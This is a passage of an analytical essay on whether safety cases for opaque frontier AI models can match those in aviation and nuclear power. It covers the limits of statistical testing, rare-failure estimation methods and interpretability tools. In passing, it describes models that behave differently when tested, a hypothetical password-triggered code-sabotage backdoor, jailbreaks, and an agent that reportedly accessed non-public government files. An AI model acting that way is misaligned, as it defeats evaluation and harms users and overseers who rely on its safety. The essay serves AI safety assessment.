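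Researchers nevertheless made both discoveries through behavioural experiments, without first understanding the weights, so behavioural evidence can reveal new kinds of hazard. But each discovery required a new kind of experiment, and running more of the existing tests would not have been enough. Automated auditors could in principle design such experiments too, if developers let them train models as well as question them.

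Staged release extends the search for hazards to real users. The developer gives the model to a few people, fixes the problems that arise, and then gives it to more people. This can reveal uses that nobody imagined, so it addresses general-purpose use better than any analysis before release. Anthropic's staff found the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview in much the same way, after an early review had missed it.

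Rare hazards can still go undetected. If a model does something disastrous once in ten million tasks, a first stage of a million tasks will probably not reveal it, but a billion tasks for the public will include about a hundred such disasters. Joshua Clymer, quoted in *should the ai safety community prioritize safety cases*, is concerned about problems that are too rare to show up in evaluations but common enough to occur in use. He suggests that developers use a variety of models whose faults don't coincide.

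A small first stage is also a poor test of hazards that arise only with many agents at once, such as those from a shared message board. A stage is useful only if somebody notices the harm before the next stage begins. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, and the agency responsible did not learn of it until 10 September.

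Nobody has yet measured whether automated auditors can recognise a kind of hazard that their training data doesn't describe. Researchers could test this by giving the auditors models with a strange fault and no hint of what to look for. They couldn't use emergent misalignment, because recent models' training data probably includes descriptions of it. They would need to discover another hazard that is just as odd, and keep it secret until the tests were finished.

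## Did design knowledge protect aviation and nuclear power?

If assessors of frontier models make mistakes because they have no design to consult, assessors of aircraft and reactors should make fewer. Airliners are indeed very safe. But engineers knew the designs of the Nimrod, the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and still failed to prevent disaster in each case.

### What the Nimrod team could have looked up

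The Nimrod safety case could have identified the danger without any new discoveries. The cross-feed duct ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of the bay, according to SPE, a society of petroleum engineers. Anyone could have learned this from a drawing or by looking inside an aircraft.

They also had a warning in November 2004, a few months before they finished, when the duct of the supplementary air-conditioning system burst on another Nimrod, XV227. According to the Review's summary, which Parallel Project Training reproduces, this should have been a "wake up call".

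In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) called the loss "a pure technical failure" but thought its deeper causes were organisational and managerial. The design could have revealed the hazard only if someone had consulted it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is harder to explain, because Boeing's engineers did analyse the part that failed. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when it flew at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose back down by moving the stabiliser, a horizontal surface on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

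On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered nearly every push but did not fully counter the last few, and all 189 people on board died. Less than five months later, another faulty reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

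Boeing had listed the hazard that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't, and rated it "major", the second lowest of four grades, because it expected pilots to deal with it. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, would immediately adjust the trim to relieve the force on their controls, and would follow the procedure they had memorised. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance.

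Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but didn't simulate the faulty sensor reading that triggered it. On the real flights, the same reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree. The pilots had to deal with several alarms, none of which identified MCAS. A different crew had the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely after switching off the stabiliser's motor, but they needed nearly four minutes to understand the problem.

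Engineers could have found this flaw in the test by using the design to trace everything that a failed sensor would affect, which would have led them to the alarms that the simulator left out. They could also have foreseen the sensor failure. By Boeing's count, 737s had 25 stall warnings around takeoff in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, mostly because of these sensors. That is about one per ten million hours, but a fleet of 4,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have more than one such failure annually.

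Boeing could not have predicted from design drawings how pilots would react, because pilots are the one part of an aircraft's control system that nobody designed. It had the same kind of evidence about pilots that AI developers have about models, which is how they behaved in a test that differed from real use. The NTSB notes that a 2002 study by the FAA and industry found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The accidents partly support the concern about opacity, because Boeing wrongly predicted something it couldn't explain from a specification, but it also made an ordinary design mistake by relying on one sensor.

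Assessors also need to be told enough about a system to ask which functions use a sensor's data. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes fragmented oversight of MCAS and a plan to downplay it.

### The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi

The designers of a nuclear plant choose a design basis, the set of worst-case events the plant must withstand. Bloomfield and Rushby give "the largest credible tsunami" as an example and acknowledge that it is hard to judge which events are credible.

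The designers of Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, allowed for a tsunami of about 3 metres. The plant's owner, TEPCO, raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and a tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded the site. The water disabled nearly all the backup generators and much of the equipment that distributed their power. Three reactors lost their cooling and melted down.

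Knowing the reactor's design could not have corrected the 5.7-metre figure, because a design doesn't show how high the sea will rise. TEPCO had another reason to doubt the figure. In 2008 it calculated that a tsunami at the site could exceed 15 metres, but it treated the result as provisional and asked for further study. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and that the company and its regulators could have foreseen it.

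However, engineers could tell from the drawings what would happen if the figure was wrong. Most of the generators stood in basements, so one flood could disable them together. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) lists false premises about the generators' independence among the errors in Fukushima's safety assessments. One air-cooled generator, at Unit 6, survived and helped save two reactors. TEPCO could have moved or waterproofed some of the equipment without first settling how large a tsunami to expect.

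Bloomfield and Rushby call this resilience beyond the design basis, and consider it much harder than resilience to the events designers planned for. It was easier here because an engineer only had to suppose that water had entered the building and trace which equipment would fail. An engineer can't trace what a frontier model will do if one of the safety case's premises about it is false.

### Why verification has a better record

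Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident to a modern aircraft has been caused by a failure in verification. According to them, investigators have attributed all such accidents to failures in requirements validation, which may also involve faults in the hazard analysis, the description of the environment or the organisation. They call the 737 MAX a typical but egregious example. MCAS mostly worked as Boeing had specified, but the specification was wrong.

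The methods behind this record are fairly basic. Engineers mostly review code, analyse it with software tools and run tests, which is slow and expensive but within their abilities. Bloomfield and Rushby think writing good safety requirements is much harder, and analysing hazards is harder still.

They don't list the accidents they have in mind, and "no accidents" seems a little too strong given the MAX. Boeing intended the aircraft to display a warning when the two sensors disagreed. The warning didn't work on the Lion Air aircraft, and neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed this before the type entered service, which was a failure of verification. The missing warning didn't make MCAS activate, but it deprived pilots and mechanics of a clue.

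This record gives some support to doubts that opacity matters. Bad requirements and missed hazards have destroyed aircraft whose engineers could explain every line of code, so explaining a model's weights would not be enough to prevent such failures. But engineers rely heavily on design knowledge to verify their systems, and they have almost eliminated accidents caused by faulty verification. Developers of frontier models can't verify a model in the same way.

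These two readings are compatible. Checks on the code can prevent many accidents even if most of the accidents that still happen come from bad requirements. Suppose engineers make 100 mistakes that would each destroy an aircraft, 90 in the code and 10 in the requirements. They catch all the mistakes in the code and half of those in the requirements. All five remaining accidents result from bad requirements, but without the checks on the code there would have been 95 accidents. These figures are invented, and the true difference would be smaller, because testers who knew nothing about the design would still catch some of the mistakes.

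### Downer's explanation of airline safety

John Downer, who teaches science and technology studies at the University of Bristol, gives assessors much less credit for the safety of airliners. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), he argues that the practices that made aviation safe transfer poorly to other technologies, and that understanding those practices should make us doubt other systems said to be ultra-reliable.

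Airliners have now flown enough hours to check the prediction that a critical system fails less than once in a billion hours, and their reliability is consistent with it. Downer finds this puzzling because he thinks doubts about the tests should make it impossible to justify such a small figure. A single test would have to run for over 114,000 years to demonstrate that failure rate, so engineers test the parts for much shorter periods and combine the results by calculating the benefit of having spares. But tests always differ from real flights, and nobody can list all the differences that matter. For example, regulators fire birds into a running engine to see whether it can withstand them. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, yet experts still argue about the type, number and speed of the birds.

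His explanation is that regulators really depend on how earlier aircraft performed, not on the tests and calculations. If they are satisfied that the changes will do no harm, they expect the new aircraft to be about as reliable. This works because manufacturers change airliners slowly. They adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after military aircraft had used them for decades.

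Manufacturers also learn from failures. After the loss of two de Havilland Comets in the early 1950s, investigators found that rectangular windows had caused cracks at their corners, which pressure tests had not revealed. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) describes how designers of new models study the shortcomings of old ones, including accidents, cancelled flights and heavy maintenance.

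Downer (2010) argues in *Anatomy of a disaster* that some accidents result from beliefs that engineers had good reason to hold but that turned out to be false. He calls these "epistemic accidents" and gives the example of an Aloha Airlines aircraft whose fuselage failed in 1988. If he is right, even a diligent assessor with all the drawings will leave some assumptions unexamined. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, however, he attributes the 737 MAX crashes to avoidable shortcomings in the design.

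Downer uses Concorde to show what happens when manufacturers abandon a familiar design. Concorde had one fatal accident in about 50,000 flights, which he says made it roughly ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. But one crash is weak evidence of an accident rate. If Concorde's true rate had been one crash in 500,000 flights, it would still have had almost a 10% chance of crashing at least once in 50,000 flights.

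The MAX also complicates Downer's argument, because Boeing developed it from an aircraft with an exceptionally long record. He could answer that MCAS was new in the respects that mattered. But the assumptions about pilots were old, and years of apparently successful use may have made them seem more reliable than they were.

A more basic problem with treating service history as an alternative to design knowledge is that people need design knowledge to use it. To learn from the Comets, investigators had to find where the metal had cracked and explain why. A regulator who relies on an earlier aircraft's record has to know what the manufacturer changed and which other parts the change could affect. A rounder window, for example, has no effect on the engines. Downer gives good reasons to think that design knowledge is not enough to predict how reliable an untried aircraft will be, but manufacturers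 still need it to improve a familiar aircraft and to decide how much of its record applies to the next one.

### Models replaced within months

Developers of frontier models fare poorly by Downer's standards. The National Academies put the time from project approval to certification of an airliner at four to five years. Airlines then fly the same type for decades. OpenAI followed Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra within months. Google DeepMind expected its argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro to cover immediate successors for only four months.

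Models do accumulate hours of use much faster than aircraft. If 500 million people each used a model for an hour a week, they would reach a billion hours in two weeks. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to reach the same total. Developers can therefore learn a lot about common faults from even a short period of public use, if somebody notices them.

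The main difficulty is deciding how much of this experience applies to the next model. Two models with the same architecture and nearly the same training data may behave differently, and nobody can compare their weights to find out which behaviours have changed. Anthropic gave the record of its earlier models less weight when it assessed Mythos Preview, but it had no established way to work out how much less.

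Developers could copy some of aviation's habits by keeping models in service longer, changing less at a time and investigating every serious incident. They would probably benefit less than aircraft manufacturers have, because a developer that trains a fault out of a model can't be sure that nothing else has changed. Further training can have unexpected side effects, such as emergent misalignment.

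### Opaque parts in nuclear plants

British nuclear engineers sometimes have to approve parts they can't fully examine. Many modern pressure and temperature sensors, known as smart instruments, contain a small computer, and the manufacturer may refuse to show customers its software. Without the specification and the code, a plant's operator can't check one against the other, so the Office for Nuclear Regulation accepts a combination of other evidence.

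Part of this evidence concerns "production excellence". The operator asks how the manufacturer wrote the requirements, developed and tested the software, and controlled changes to it. If there are gaps, the operator has to do further work to compensate for them. The rest comes from "independent confidence-building measures", in which people independent of the manufacturer check the finished instrument. They may test it, study its record in other plants, or analyse its code if they can obtain it. The more the plant's safety depends on the instrument, the more rigorous these checks have to be.

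So a regulator can accept a component without seeing all of its design, which counts against the claim that safety cases always need complete design knowledge. Developers of frontier models could provide similar evidence, and outside evaluators already do some independent checking. But the programmers of a smart instrument know how it works, even if its design is kept secret from the regulator, so evidence that they worked carefully is also evidence that somebody understood the software and checked it. Frontier models are opaque even to their developers, who can be just as careful without anyone gaining that understanding.

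A smart instrument also has a narrow job. Testers can check its pressure readings against an accurate gauge, but they have no equivalent standard for a model that can write programs or give legal advice.

Nuclear engineers also know what surrounds the instrument, and can limit how much depends on it. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that operators can judge the state of a reactor's core from a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity, without monitoring its internal details. A separate protection system can then act if a measurement leaves the safe range. The FAA likewise certifies whole aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software on its own, because the software's safety depends on where it is installed. The developer of a general-purpose model often can't know where the model will be installed.

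### Why nobody can compare the failure rates

Nobody has figures for how often safety cases fail in industries with and without design knowledge, and it would be hard even to define a failure. If XV230 had landed safely, its safety case would have contained the same errors, but probably nobody would have counted it as a failure. An accident also doesn't by itself prove a safety case wrong, because a sound case may accept a one-in-a-million risk.

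It is also unclear what to count, because a safety case may cover one instrument, a power station or a whole fleet of aircraft. Companies keep many safety cases confidential. Accident rates are no substitute, because they also depend on how dangerous the work is, how well equipment is maintained and how much it is used. A company with a poor safety case may run a safe plant because its operators are good.

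Even a perfect count of nuclear accidents would be little help in judging how reliable reactors are because, as Downer points out, reactors are too few and too varied for anyone to test experts' predictions. Suppose experts predict one meltdown per 100,000 years of operation for a design, but the true rate is ten times higher. If operators ran twenty such reactors for 40 years, there would still be about a 92% chance of no meltdown.

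Frontier models have an even shorter record. Developers have published few safety cases for them, and a company that replaces a model after six months gives its safety case little time to fail.

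## Can statistical testing make up for missing design knowledge?

Although nobody can compare how often safety cases fail, a developer can measure how often a model fails by testing it on a large random sample of the tasks it will be used for. This measurement doesn't depend on any theory of how the model works, so opacity would matter much less if such testing were enough to support a safety case.

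The philosopher Alex John London defended a similar view of medical AI in his 2019 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. He argued that careful tests of accuracy should matter more than explanations, partly because plausible explanations have misled doctors before. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that patients got better gave doctors good reason to use both drugs.

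The argument for statistical testing is strong because tests can reveal common failures even when nobody knows their cause. If a drug harms one patient in ten, a large trial will almost certainly reveal it, whether the cause lies in the liver, the heart or some undiscovered process. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation in ten, a large random sample of conversations will reveal that too. But rare failures require much larger samples, which makes testing for them difficult.

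### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so

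*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. The probability that the true rate is below the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the trials.

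If none of 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 10,000 of ten million people who took the drug would suffer it, which is one reason regulators keep collecting reports after they approve a drug. OpenAI simulated 54,218 past coding tasks before it released Astra. By the same calculation, any kind of misbehaviour that never appeared in them could still occur in up to about 1 in 18,000 tasks.

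### A billion hours without a failure

Aviation regulators want some failures to occur less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, engineers would need 3 billion failure-free hours to show this by testing alone. One autopilot would have to run for about 340,000 years, and a thousand autopilots for 340 years.

Two papers published in 1993 showed that testers can do little to shorten such tests. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that testers with a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

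Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could save time by fixing each bug as they found it and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

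In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why testing and fixing software brings diminishing returns. Testing tends to expose the faults that cause errors most often first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

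They also give a simple rule for an assessor who starts out knowing nothing about a system's reliability. If it has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure. By the same reasoning, an assessor must already have seen a billion failure-free hours to expect an even chance of a billion more.

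Cars are easier to test because people accept many more deaths on the road than in the air. American road accidents killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A company with thousands of cars on the road could finish much sooner, but a test on that scale would involve the public.

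### What changes when tests are cheap

Developers can test a language model much faster than an aircraft, because they can run thousands of copies at once and nobody gets hurt if one fails. If a developer tries ten million prompts and finds no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10 million. But if the public sends the model a billion prompts a day, a rate just under that bound could mean about 300 failures a day.

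The test result is compatible with anything from no failures to 300 a day. More generally, *n* clean tests are compatible with up to 3*m*/*n* failures in *m* uses, so to rule out even one failure on average, a developer has to test the model three times as much as people will use it. After 3 billion clean tests, a model that serves a billion prompts a day for 200 days could still fail 200 times. For this reason, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in deployment.

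Whether 300 failures a day are acceptable depends on how severe they are. A company can apologise for 300 rude replies, but a single reply that helps someone make a biological weapon could be catastrophic. Testing that is easy to do can therefore support a safety case for frequent, minor harms but still be much too weak for the rare, severe harms that safety cases for frontier models are mostly about.

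Running millions of tests is practical only when each test is short. If the danger is that an agent will misbehave ten hours into a task, ten million trials would take 100 million hours. Ten thousand copies running continuously would need more than a year to finish them, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The upper bound applies only to the mix of inputs that the testers sampled. That mix should match the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs and situations the system meets in real use. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of questions about a particular medicine, and 1 in 100,000 test prompts is about that medicine. Ten million prompts will include about 100 such questions, and there is a 37% chance that the model answers them all safely. If a news story then raises the share to 1 in 1,000,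 a billion prompts a day will produce about 10,000 dangerous answers, instead of the 300 that the upper bound suggested.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that innocent rewording of a prompt could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In ordinary software, design knowledge can show which differences between inputs don't matter. If an engineer can see that a program never reads the outside temperature, he knows that results from testing it in summer also apply in winter. Nobody can read a frontier model's weights and list the features of a prompt that make no difference.

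The trials also have to be independent. If a program generates ten million prompts by filling in 1,000 templates, and the model's failures depend mainly on the template, the testers effectively have about 1,000 trials. The upper bound is then 3 in 1,000, which is ten thousand times higher than it would be for ten million independent trials. In ordinary software, two inputs that take the same path through the code are nearly the same test, and engineers can check which path each input takes. Testers of a neural network have to guess which prompts are near-duplicates from how similar they look.

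Strictly speaking, any change to the system resets the count of failure-free operation to zero. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make software, so engineers who fix a bug need to see another long period without failures. Aircraft engineers can reduce the retesting by tracing what the repair affects, but a developer who fine-tunes a model to correct one fault can't.

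A developer might instead argue that its methods have always produced safe models. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success, after *n* successes in *n* attempts, at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for an assessor who initially knows nothing about how good the methods are. Eight safe models in a row would therefore justify only 90% confidence that the ninth is safe. Even that figure assumes that the new model resembles the old ones in every way that matters.

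Random testing provides little evidence about deliberate attacks, because attackers don't choose prompts at random. If one prompt in a trillion makes a model reveal dangerous instructions, ten million random prompts will almost certainly not include it. An attacker who finds it can use it every time and publish it for others. The statistical calculation would also be invalid if the model behaved differently when it detected a test, however many trials the testers ran.

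Finally, statistical testing depends on recognising failures. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier argument about twenty years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubts were therefore now whether the test equipment worked and whether the program checking the answers was correct.

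Ten million answers are too many for people to read, so another model usually has to grade them. If the grader detects only half of the failures, the upper bound doubles to 6 in 10 million. If it can't detect some kind of failure, perhaps because nobody thought to score it, the test gives no upper bound for that kind. A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000 will also produce 1,000 false alarms, and a tired reviewer may dismiss a real failure along with them.

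### Testing the software that shuts down a reactor

The protection software in a nuclear power station comes much closer to meeting these assumptions. It reads a limited set of measurements, such as temperature and pressure, and must shut the reactor down if they show that an accident is beginning. Testers can choose accidents at random, according to how often engineers expect them, simulate the readings that each would produce, such as those from a broken pipe or a failed pump, and check that the software shuts the reactor down. The software has one job, so a failure is easy to recognise, and operators can leave it unchanged for years.

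It also has to act very rarely, so testers can simulate centuries of accidents in a few weeks. Butler and Finelli allow for such cases, and calculated that if a system received only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could complete tests in 16 days that would take over a million years for flight-control software.

The table applies the rule of three to protection software, assuming that each simulated accident takes a minute and the testers use one machine.

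| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean tests needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10 million demands | 30 million | 57 years |
| 1 in a billion demands | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

Testing can easily support the claims in the first two rows. The third row is the requirement Littlewood and Strigini give for the protection system of Sizewell B, a British reactor, and the fourth is the requirement for the UK EPR, a later design. Testers could use many machines at once, but they would still need to be sure their simulated accidents were realistic enough to justify such extreme figures. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for safety software but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

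Even the feasible tests depend on design knowledge, though more on knowledge of the reactor than of the software. Engineers know which accidents to simulate and what the sensors would show in each because they know how the plant works. The developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable description of the situations the model will face.

### How much does an assessor have to believe beforehand?

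Regulators can accept fewer tests if they have other reasons to trust the software. In principle, Bayes' rule shows how to combine these reasons with the test results. But the full calculation requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate before the tests, and nobody can justify all those numbers.

Bloomfield, Littlewood and other researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. The assessor states only the beliefs that he can justify, and the method then makes the most pessimistic assumption about everything else. Suppose an assessor has studied the design of some protection software and is 90% confident that it will never fail. He won't say anything about the other 10%. If the software is imperfect and fails with probability *q*, then after *n* clean tests the chance of a failure on the next demand is

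0.1*q*(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

The method finds the *q* that makes the chance of failure as large as possible. The tests would almost certainly have exposed a fault with a very high *q*, and a fault with a very low *q* would rarely cause a failure. The worst value is slightly more than 1/*n*, which gives a chance of failure of about 0.04/*n*, or about 1 in 76,000 after 3,000 tests without a failure.

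If the assessor is only 50% confident that the software is perfect, the same 3,000 tests give an upper bound of about 1 in 11,000 on the chance of failure per demand. If he has no such confidence, they guarantee nothing, because the most pessimistic starting point is then certainty that the software is bad, and someone certain of this will attribute any number of passed tests to luck.

Nobody can claim 90% confidence that a frontier model is perfect, but an assessor can start from a weaker belief. Suppose she is 80% confident that a model fails at most once in 100 million prompts. After ten million prompts without a failure, the method gives her about 91% confidence that it fails at most once in ten million. If her initial confidence were 20%, the same tests would give her only 38% confidence in the same conclusion.

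Testing can't fully replace design knowledge, mainly because an assessor needs strong initial confidence to conclude from a feasible amount of testing that failures are extremely rare. Littlewood and Strigini found that an assessor who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only 1,000, must have nearly that much confidence before testing starts. In aviation and nuclear power, this initial confidence comes largely from studying how engineers designed and built the system. The developer of a frontier model has to get it from earlier models, training records and other tests, which are weaker grounds for it.

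But they were almost as sceptical about design knowledge. They examined mathematical proofs, good engineering practice and independently written backup programs, and concluded that even combined with testing, these often fell several orders of magnitude short. In 2011 they thought this was still broadly true. So assessors couldn't rigorously demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours even for software whose design they understood. Opacity matters more at moderate reliability levels, where a good design argument and a few thousand tests can together justify a claim that neither could support alone.

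Littlewood and Strigini thought society should sometimes accept a less demanding requirement for a new system, and do so openly as a political decision about risk. Developers of frontier models could follow this advice by publishing the failure rate their tests can support and letting others judge whether it is low enough.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Some researchers hope to estimate very low failure rates without running billions of tests. One technique is importance sampling, in which testers deliberately choose inputs that are likely to cause a failure and then correct for this. Suppose a model fails only on prompts that contain a certain word, which appears in one prompt in a million. The testers put the word in half of their prompts, which makes it 500,000 times as common as in real use. If the model fails on 1% of all test prompts, they divide this by 500,000 to estimate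 a failure rate of 2 in 100 million in real use.

Wu and Hilton compared this technique with one that doesn't need to find any failures in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). The second technique records a model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fits a statistical distribution to it, and calculates how often the activity should become extreme enough to produce the unwanted output. They tried to estimate how often small models would choose a particular next token on random inputs. They measured the true rates, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running each model about 4 billion times. Each technique could run the model only about 65,000 times.

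Both techniques did better than plain random testing, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still want to develop the other technique, because importance sampling doesn't work if nobody can find an input that causes the failure. They hope such methods could eventually detect a model that behaves well only during training. But their largest model had four layers, they drew the tokens in each input independently, and they studied a single output token. A harmful plan that an agent carries out over several hours would be much harder to analyse.

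A model's answers vary, so a prompt that produces a safe answer once may produce a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each prompt in a small test. They then used the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest one in a much larger set of prompts.

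The prediction relies on a regular pattern. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability of a harmful answer to the riskiest of *n* prompts, then −log *Q*(*n*) tends to shrink by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. If it shrinks by a fifth, from 10 for 100 prompts to 8 for 1,000, it should be 6.4 for 10,000 prompts and about 5.1 for 100,000. The corresponding probabilities rise from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 3,000, 1 in 600 and 1 in 170. A developer could therefore see the danger growing before any prompt had produced a harmful answer.

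Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider range of tests, the average error was about fiftyfold. In most of the misuse tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence because this took less computation than generating and judging whole answers. They never forecast for more than a thousand times as many prompts as they had sampled, and they assumed that people using the model would send the same kinds of prompts as the testers.

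Later work by Angell and colleagues reduced the number of tests required. They first showed that testing a single answer to each prompt can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took its most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74%. They then altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model and corrected for the change. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to produce similar estimates. But it requires access to that internal activity, which outside assessors of a commercial model usually don't have.

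*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often rare events occur using only a model's answers. The method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, if one answer in ten exceeds 1,000 words, one in ten of those exceeds 2,000, and one in ten of those exceeds 4,000, then one answer in a thousand exceeds 4,000. At each step, the testers make small changes to the prompts that gave the longest answers so far. With as few as 200 tests, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would produce extremely long answers.

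Their prompts come from a mathematical rule for assembling tokens, not from real users. The estimates varied considerably when they changed the rule, and they warn that the figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. So the method measures rare events with less computation, but testers still need to know the operational profile.

It also helps that answer length varies by degree, so testers can tell from a 2,000-word answer that they are getting closer. The method used by Jones and colleagues likewise depends on some prompts being slightly more likely to cause harm. Suppose instead that a model sabotages its user's code only when the prompt contains a particular password. Prompts without the password would all look equally harmless, so even the ten riskiest would not reveal the danger, and the forecast would stay close to zero however far the testers extended it.

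## Can interpretability supply the missing design knowledge?

If a model sabotages code only when it sees a certain password, testers may never trigger the sabotage with prompts. Someone who could read the weights as engineers read code could look for the password. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a similar hope in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Developers can now discover a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards) only by trying it. If they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

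Nobody can yet read a frontier model in this way, but interpretability researchers can explain some of what happens inside one. An assessor needs to know which safety claims those partial explanations can support.

### Four methods

While a language model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called an activation. Anyone with the weights can record these numbers exactly, but it is hard to work out what they represent.

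A probe is a simple classifier that reads activations. To build one, researchers run the model on, say, 2,000 harmful requests and 2,000 harmless ones, and record the activation *x* at one layer. They then choose a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

*w* · *x* + *b*

is positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones. Finally, they try the probe on new requests, preferably of a different kind. If it works, the activation contains information about harmfulness. The model may still ignore that information when it answers.

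Researchers can build a probe only for something they have already thought of. They use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts they haven't listed in advance. An autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

*x* ≈ *z*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *z<sub>m</sub>d<sub>m</sub>*

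In a typical case, *x* has 2,304 numbers and the list has 73,728 directions. Training penalises errors in the sum and large values of *z*, so most of the *z*s end up at zero. Researchers then collect the passages on which a direction, usually called a feature, is most active, and a person or another model writes a label for it, such as "legal terminology". When the feature is active again, researchers can claim that the model is processing something like those passages, but the label is a guess.

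Circuit tracing connects features into a chain of causes. Suppose a model completes the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Researchers replace parts of the model with an approximation made of labelled features, then calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. After they discard the weak connections, the resulting diagram may run from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They test it on the original model by replacing the activity for Texas with the activity for California. If the answer changes to Sacramento, they have good evidence that the model reached "Austin" by way of Texas. This evidence covers only one prompt, and the approximation may omit part of the calculation for that prompt.

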